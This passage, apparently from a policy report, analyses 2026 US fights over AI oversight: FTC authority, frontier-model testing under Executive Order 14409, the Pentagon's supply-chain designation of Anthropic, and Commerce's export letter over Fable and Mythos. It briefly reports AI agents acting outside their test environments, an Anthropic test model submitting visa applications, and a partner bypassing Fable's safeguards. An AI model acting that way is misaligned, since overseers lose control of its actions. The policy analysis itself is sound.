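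The more implied promises the FTC finds in an AI product, the more it resembles a general regulator. Moriarty points out that users might also expect a chatbot to keep their data secure and to recommend products without favoring advertisers. A future commission could apply the same reasoning to answers about vaccines or climate science, as the advocacy groups warn.

The FTC has already moved beyond advertising. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said in September 2026 that existing law covers companies whose AI agents cause harm. The FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It was looking at how they control agents and handle consumers' data, and at incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments. Section 5 may well cover a company that promised better safeguards than it had,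 but it would be a less natural basis for deciding which safeguards every developer needs.

If the FTC declines to set standards for AI models, it can still sue a developer that lies to its customers, but it has little basis for preempting state standards. The FCC ran into a similar problem in 2018, when it gave up most of its authority over broadband and tried to stop states from regulating it as well. According to Public Knowledge, every court that has since considered the question has ruled that the FCC couldn't block state regulation without authority of its own over broadband.

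## Who tests frontier models in the United States, and why did agencies fight over it?

An agency can test a developer's models without legal power over the developer, as long as the developer agrees. The Commerce Department has tested frontier models on that basis since the Biden administration, through a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the Treasury, national security officials and several White House offices wanted a share of the work. No statute clearly assigns it to one agency, so the outcome depended on presidential orders, personal influence and which agency already had people who could run the tests.

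### Testing by agreement

The center opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and changed its name again in 2026. NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

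These agreements last only as long as both sides want them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set reporting thresholds for the most powerful models, but President Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Since then, CAISI has had no way to demand a model or delay a release. It also has a small budget, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a "tiny" division of the government.

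### Mythos and the rival claims

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that nobody has yet had a chance to fix. The Next Web reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 of them. Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners. OpenAI then previewed a model with similar abilities to selected companies and agencies, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

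Several parts of the government had a plausible interest in such a model:

- Commerce had the testing agreements and the staff.
- National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models with these offensive skills before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that works on cybersecurity policy, proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence.
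- The Treasury was worried about banks. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting with financial executives when Anthropic first previewed Mythos.

A group of pro-industry aides argued against regulation by any of them, because they thought it would cost American companies their lead.

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from anonymous sources. An industry source told Axios of a "tug-of-war" between civilian and national security officials over where testing should happen (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*). Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also disagreed over their roles. Their sources said Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect critical infrastructure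 and the financial system. Some of these sources work in the administration and may favor one side, so their accounts are better evidence that a dispute existed than of who was right.

Two episodes in the dispute were visible to the public. CAISI's announcement of its new agreements disappeared from NIST's website within days. The claim that staff were told to remove it without explanation comes only from an anonymous source. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was studying a process for future AI models "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, and Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs."

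### The order Trump cancelled

On May 21 Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models at a ceremony with technology executives. He cancelled the event at the last minute, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI.

Accounts of the cancelled draft conflict. The Next Web, citing a text that Axios had obtained, says the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers to report to the government. CSIS compared a leaked draft with the final order and found them largely similar. Both made sharing models voluntary, but the final order notably cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30. The two accounts may describe different drafts. CSIS's is probably more reliable, because CSIS compared the two texts and is unlikely to have missed a mandate for CAISI.

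The reason for the change is less certain. A source told Axios that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who was still influential, secured the 30 days and the voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*). The final text is consistent with this account, but also with Trump having changed his own mind.

### What the June order assigns

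Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The White House's text of the order divides the work like this:

| Task | Who leads | Who is consulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design classified tests of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury; the War Department, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); Homeland Security, through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's science and technology assistant; Commerce, through the director of NIST |
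| Determine when a model is a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; science and technology assistant; director of CISA; others in the War Department |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director; NSA; CISA |

Commerce appears only in the first row, as a department to consult. The NSA director does not have to consult it about covered models, even though it was the department with the testing agreements. The order never mentions CAISI, though NIST, CAISI's parent institute, can advise on the design of the tests. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne told Axios. A Commerce spokesperson declined to discuss it (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*).

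The order is slightly ambiguous about the NSA director's power. It directs the three lead departments to determine the threshold for a covered model, then assigns "such a determination" to the director. This could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. Either way, the director has the main say over which models the framework covers.

A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days of early access. It can also ask whether a model still under development is covered and help choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. The public release may come considerably later than the release to those partners. The order also requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

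The order has no rule for a disagreement at the end of the 30 days. If government testers found on day 25 that a model could break into a common hospital system, and the software's maker needed six weeks to fix the flaw, no agency could use the order to extend the review. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, concludes in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that developers could apparently release the model despite the government's concerns. It adds that they would have to consider the legal and financial backlash, which may matter more to them than the order.

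The Treasury's clearinghouse handles the software flaws that models find. If three companies scan the same water utility's software, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scans, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to patch first. CSIS questions why the Treasury leads this work while the agencies with most of the government's cyber expertise are only consulted. One reason is that Bessent had taken an early interest and had good contacts with banks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

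CSIS also sees the role given to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as a sign of politics. The text supports this only weakly, because Wiles acts through the National Cyber Director, whose office has expertise in the subject.

The clause against licensing doesn't limit the powers that agencies have under other laws, and a later section of the order expressly preserves those powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used its export-control powers in a letter that led Anthropic to suspend access to two models.

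Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that added more agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. CAISI could therefore ask to test a developer's model under its agreement with the developer, while the NSA could ask to test the same model under the order and the Energy Department could ask under the memorandum.

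### How Commerce came back

On paper, Commerce had lost. By October, however, it was reportedly managing the reviews of frontier models.

The June letter to Anthropic was the turning point, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been out of favor, partly because colleagues thought he had a poor grasp of his department's jurisdiction. After the letter, he led talks about access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit, while CAISI's director, Chris Fall, and Cairncross both held technical meetings in Washington. The division of work had become unclear. Bessent, for example, was Amazon's point of contact when it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, although the Treasury doesn't oversee model testing.

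Commerce also had practical advantages. By June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had agreements with CAISI. The department also controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which gave developers a strong reason to cooperate with it. The order put CISA, the Treasury and the NSA in charge. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The NSA had the expertise but had lost its leaders in a purge the year before.

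That explanation is partly inference, because the framework for reviewing covered models, which the order set a deadline of August 1 for, is not public. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working out secret safety measures with companies, and that lawmakers were criticizing its strategy as "ad-hoc". Axios reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the White House had finalized the framework but not released it by the time of a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework formally gave the reviews to Commerce or Commerce simply took them on.

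The same Axios article describes a new rivalry between Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One unnamed source dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and the office's director, Michael Kratsios, told reporters, "We're one team."

### What happened to the testing center

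While Commerce gained influence, its testing center became weaker. In April, Collin Burns left the director's job after less than a week. Sources told the Washington Post that officials had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse program for software flaws. Commerce took part, but the White House did not list CAISI among the participants, according to a Ukrainian-language report (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*).

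On September 29 the White House unveiled an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI was then renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

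On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. If so, Commerce was willing to share control in April, before the worst of the fighting. The official may also have wanted the move to look like cooperation rather than a defeat for the department.

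According to ABC News, by November 8 the center's staff were reporting to the White House, and the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The arrangement appears to be informal. CAISI tests models under agreements with companies, not under a statutory duty that only Congress could reassign, so the White House can gain considerable control just by changing who supervises the staff.

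The halt to publications may do more lasting damage than the change of supervisors. When a testing center publishes its methods, hospital and bank regulators can use them, and outside researchers can find mistakes. Without publications, other agencies have to ask for the center's results or repeat its work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and work with industry. Press accounts differed on who would lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) named Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its leader and listed Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among the members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Clayton would lead it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

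The Super Intelligence Force had four leaders by its first official meeting, on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton is the chair, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, is a vice chair. The other two are Ferguson and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and none of the four comes from Commerce.

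At that meeting, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) applications; and the control of models and accountability for what they do. This is much broader than Executive Order 14409, which deals with cyber capabilities. Sacks was a co-chair of the council in May, so one of the people who reportedly weakened the June order could also influence the council's account of the risks.

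Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord with AI companies, which Trump has called "morally binding". Michael will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of such incidents. But according to a White House account of the first meeting, the members discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the warning.

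The Force may not lead to a single regulator. Kupor has said that regulation might be divided among agencies. That would suit products such as dosing software and loan-screening tools, which already have regulators, but it wouldn't settle who tests the model that both run on. The agencies had been fighting over that question since April.

### Which part of government should lead?

Commerce's main argument for civilian testing is that companies will cooperate with it. Its officials said that having intelligence agencies run the tests would discourage developers from volunteering, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. The argument is somewhat persuasive as long as developers can refuse testing. A civilian center can also cover risks outside the NSA's specialty, such as AI models helping people make biological weapons.

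National security officials reply that the people testing a model able to attack computer systems need to know how real attackers work, and much of that knowledge is classified. Civilian testing also offers less of an advantage if the center publishes nothing and its staff answer to the White House.

The case for having the NSA test models is strongest for cyber capabilities. Its experts can judge whether a foreign government could immediately use a flaw that a model finds. Keeping the threshold classified also avoids showing attackers what the government considers dangerous.

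However, that secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret in order to exploit it. Having the Treasury run the clearinghouse reduces this problem somewhat, because another department then coordinates the repairs, but only for the flaws it hears about.

Commerce and the NSA could also each test every model, but a second review would add little if Commerce only ran the NSA's classified tests.

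Supporters of White House leadership can argue that only the President can settle a dispute between Commerce, the Treasury and the War Department. In an emergency, a White House official may also be able to convene all three within hours. Clayton's appointment takes this approach further by giving the intelligence director a broad role in domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

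White House officials were on several sides of the 2026 dispute. Cairncross clashed with Bessent, Kratsios's office competed with Commerce, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, reportedly joined Sacks in pushing for the clause against licensing. White House staff also change often. Sacks left in March, and by June another senior AI adviser and Cairncross's head of policy were planning to leave. The Brennan Center is more concerned about favoritism, since some AI developers have donated to Trump or his projects and can take their complaints directly to him. An examiner who reports to the White House may find it hard to fail a model soon after its developer has spoken to the President.

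## Which US agency can stop a model from being used?

No US agency has a general power to take an AI model off the market. But in 2026, two departments restricted access to Anthropic's models using powers Congress had given them for other purposes. The Pentagon used laws against tampering with government systems to exclude Claude from its own work and that of its contractors. The Commerce Department used export controls to require a license before any foreigner could use two newer models, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

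### The contract dispute behind the Pentagon's ban

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used the model. The Pentagon still gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

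That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the Pentagon, defends that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military cannot be sure it can rely on a product if the vendor controls its lawful uses.

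On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

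Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, both of which let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk". Congress defined the term differently in each:

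| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | 2011 defense authorization act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
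| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful (September 25, 2026) |

Anthropic had to split its challenge into two cases because the 2018 law sends disputes over exclusions straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It filed one case there and the other in San Francisco, both on March 9. The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban.

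The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking the actions before her while the case continued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

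In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert attacks on a system, not open disagreements about contract terms.

The Pentagon had little evidence for its fears. Its rationale came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, who was then negotiating the contract. The department's rules required the risk assessment to come from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later stopped pressing that claim and didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company couldn't access a deployed model. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they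 were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, ruling against Anthropic. Judge Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the argument that Anthropic manipulates the product by shaping each new version of Claude through training, and could leave the military without functions it needs. The lack of a remote off switch didn't matter much, because the Pentagon would have to install new versions to keep up. The majority also held that Anthropic's later chance to respond had cured any lack of notice.

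One problem with this reading is that every developer shapes its models through training. At the May hearing, Katsas stressed that Claude was unpredictable, but Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that other AI models are opaque too. If ordinary training is manipulation, the definition covers almost every developer, and a supplier's protection depends mainly on the Secretary's judgment. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

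In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a narrower kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar objection, though CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

The majority's concern about new versions is more persuasive, because a new version may behave differently from one that passed the Pentagon's tests. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why that wouldn't be enough.

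The two definitions explain only part of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both courts could be right about the statutes. The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. Lin concluded that he was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought he was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term.

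On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

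### What the designation covered

Neither statute let the Pentagon ban Claude from the wider economy. Section 3252 applies only to the department's national security systems and the products that go into them. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the prohibition to defense contracts. Defense contractors could still lawfully use Claude for unrelated commercial work, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding that.

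The civilian agencies stopped using Claude because of Trump's order, not the Pentagon's designation. The Treasury, the State Department, the Office of Personnel Management and several others cut off access within days. Lin's ruling freed them from that order, so they could go back to Anthropic, or still choose another supplier for lawful reasons. By mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use Mythos.

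The ruling did not free the Pentagon in the same way, because the case before Lin did not include the designation under the 2018 law. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on September 3 that the label still applied to the department and the defense industry. He could have been relying on the 2018-law designation, so he was not necessarily defying the court. The exclusion also stayed in place after NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026.

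The ban worried many companies it didn't legally cover. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A large buyer can therefore discourage others from using a model, at least until a court defines the limits of its power.

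### The letter of June 12

Three months after Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off a model the government needed, the Commerce Department made the company shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released. A letter that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, required an export license before the company could give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

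The letter was an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a given item. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends these letters under the Export Administration Regulations, and they take effect at once, without the public comment that a new rule normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one so broadly.

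Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationality. The account, credit card and internet address of a French student in Boston, for example, may not reveal the student's citizenship. Within hours the company withdrew both models worldwide, so a license requirement for foreigners also cut off every American customer.

The government and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, which comes from David Sacks, the former White House adviser. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the tester found a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models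 could also find.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the analysis to CAISI, the department's testing center. The public can't check that analysis, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. A developer might hesitate to cooperate with the center if its voluntary tests can lead to a compulsory order.

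Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over it on June 23. Commerce partially reversed the restriction around the end of June, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. The reversal settled the immediate dispute, but no court tested Commerce's legal theory.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions, and neither closely fits the letter. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter identified no military-intelligence use and covered every foreign national, including a Canadian schoolteacher. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits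 a frontier model better, but Commerce still has to show that Anthropic was exporting the technology.

The regulations cover both sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", in which somebody in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. For example, an American engineer who hands secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California has made a deemed export to China.

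For a chatbot, the answer depends on what the foreign person receives:

| Event | Is it an export? |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic copies a model's weights to a server in France | The clearest case, if the weights are controlled |
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights in California | Probably a release, and so a deemed export |
| A foreign user receives information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon | Arguably, because the answer itself may be controlled technology |
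| A foreign user receives a recipe for onion soup | Very hard to call one |

Commerce's control over the weights seems plausible, because they are the technology itself and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. However, the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that put some model weights on the control list, and the regulations exempt published software. Ordinary users also never receive the weights, since they only send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back.

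To reach those users, Commerce would probably have to argue that access to a model counts as a release of its technology. BIS's earlier position makes that difficult. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. By that reasoning, a company that answers a foreign customer's prompts hasn't exported its model, just as a company that lets the customer run calculations on its computers hasn't exported the computers.

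Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, the line between using a model and acquiring it becomes less clear. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes, with a lot of effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. It would be odd to treat every chatbot answer as a release merely because someone could laboriously copy a model's abilities from its answers.

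Rozenshtein also raises the theory that individual answers could count as technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some instructions for cyberattacks might qualify. This theory avoids the question of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it justifies a control on dangerous answers, while the letter required a license for the models themselves. Commerce could defend that requirement only by showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

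The House seems to have doubted that existing export controls cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if remote access already counted as an export, though one chamber's vote doesn't settle what an older statute means.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework for the letter "at least facially plausible", more so than that for the supply chain designation, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter's text. His opinion carries some weight because he gave Commerce the benefit of the doubt even though he had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case. The Harvard analysis was based on the letter itself, but it calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Answering an ordinary user's prompt looks much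 more like a service than an export.

### Why the Treasury's power doesn't fit either

If a model's answer counts as a service, the Treasury might seem better placed than Commerce to restrict it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The office's sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud services, so it wouldn't need to argue that anyone had received the model's technology.

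But Congress has barred the use of this sanctions power against "informational materials", to protect the free exchange of ideas. A chatbot's answers arguably count as such materials, and Legion Legaltech argued this in its lawsuit. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

An existing emergency order on information technology doesn't solve the problem because it was designed to keep risky foreign products out of American networks, while the June letter concerned foreigners' use of an American product. The order also directs agencies to identify particular countries or people as foreign adversaries. That might justify blocking a Chinese military laboratory, but not all foreigners.

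Commerce and the Treasury therefore each have part of the authority needed to stop a model from being used. Commerce can act overnight against one company, but its power is over exports. The Treasury can restrict services, but it faces a stronger limit on restricting information. Commerce can't use the Treasury's broader power, because Congress granted the two powers in different statutes. A letter signed by both departments wouldn't supply the missing authority either.

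### One department to stop a model, four to license it

Commerce shares export license applications with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which also review them. Kessler told the House committee that Commerce does not need formal sign-off from those departments to send an is-informed letter, and that the June letter went through no interagency review. Commerce could therefore impose the license requirement alone, but it would have shared any application from Anthropic with the other three departments.

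One of them was the Pentagon, which was then fighting Anthropic in court. Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to remove the company. Negotiating changes to the letter directly with Commerce was probably more attractive to Anthropic, since it didn't depend on the Pentagon's opinion of an application.

The argument for letting Commerce act alone is speed. A model can spread to millions of users in a day, and a public rulemaking would give attackers months to exploit any serious flaw in its safeguards. Requiring several departments to agree would prevent most wrongful stops, but, as in the earlier example of three reviewers, it would also leave a larger share of dangerous models available. If each of four departments independently missed 20% of dangerous models and all four had to object, 59% would stay available.

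The need for speed is a reason not to give every department a veto, but departments can still be asked for their views. The Energy Department's weapons scientists or the NSA's hackers might have been able to say within a day whether the bypass was serious. Their advice would be most useful if they ran their own tests instead of relying on CAISI's. The need for speed also justifies a restriction better in its first few days than in its third week, by which time the other departments could have reviewed it.

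Kessler also sees the letters as an incentive to follow the voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409. He told lawmakers that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. That helps the government get access to models, but it makes the process less voluntary than it appears in the order. A developer that declines a test can't know whether BIS will send it a letter, because there is no public rule for when BIS sends them.

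Lawmakers from both parties criticized the bureau at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Just Security makes the more modest request that Commerce publish guidance explaining the threat, what a company must do to end a restriction, and whether other models might be restricted in the same way.

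Public reasons would have been particularly useful here because government agencies were using or preparing to use Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic and Commerce was negotiating with it. 杨's Chinese-language article, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, reports that the Commerce Secretary said in early September that Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government. The Pentagon responded that the company was still a supply chain risk.

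## What did biotechnology's Coordinated Framework get right and wrong?

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department both acted against Anthropic under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. US agencies have regulated biotechnology in much the same way for forty years. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that genetic engineering didn't need its own law, and divided its products among agencies that already regulated drugs, pesticides and crops. This policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, is still in force. It has worked best for products that clearly resembled something an agency already regulated. It suited engineered animals poorly, and in one case agencies passed responsibility for a product among themselves for years.

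### Dividing the work by use

Genetic engineering lets scientists move genes between organisms that could not breed with each other. By the early 1980s companies wanted to release engineered microbes and plants outdoors, and it was unclear whether laws written for ordinary products were enough. A White House working group began reviewing those laws in spring 1984. The group found the laws mostly adequate, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986).

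The working group did not seek a new law because existing laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner. A single statute also looked impractical, because engineered products had so many uses, which different agencies already regulated. Companies wanted a quick answer too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies ‘flash a thumbs-up’ on US guidelines* describes an industry that had complained of "regulatory quicksand" and welcomed the result, though a critic called the new rules rubber stamps.

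The framework assigns each product to an agency according to its use. A drug made by engineered bacteria goes to the FDA like any other drug. Where possible, one agency handles each use, and where several must review a product, one of them leads. Part of the 1986 chart looks like this:

| Product | Agencies involved | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human drugs and medical devices | FDA | FDA alone |
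| Foods and food additives | FDA; Agriculture Department's food inspectors | FDA |
| Plants and animals | Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS); the department's food inspectors and the FDA for food uses | APHIS |
| Microbes released as pesticides | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); APHIS if the microbe needs one of its permits | EPA |

The agencies also agreed to make their reviews equally rigorous and to let one another's scientists take part. But a lead agency couldn't give the others orders. According to Hoffmann (1989), an earlier plan would have created a board with the power to supervise and review, but the committee created instead only coordinated. A separate White House group was to recommend solutions to disputes over jurisdiction, not decide them.

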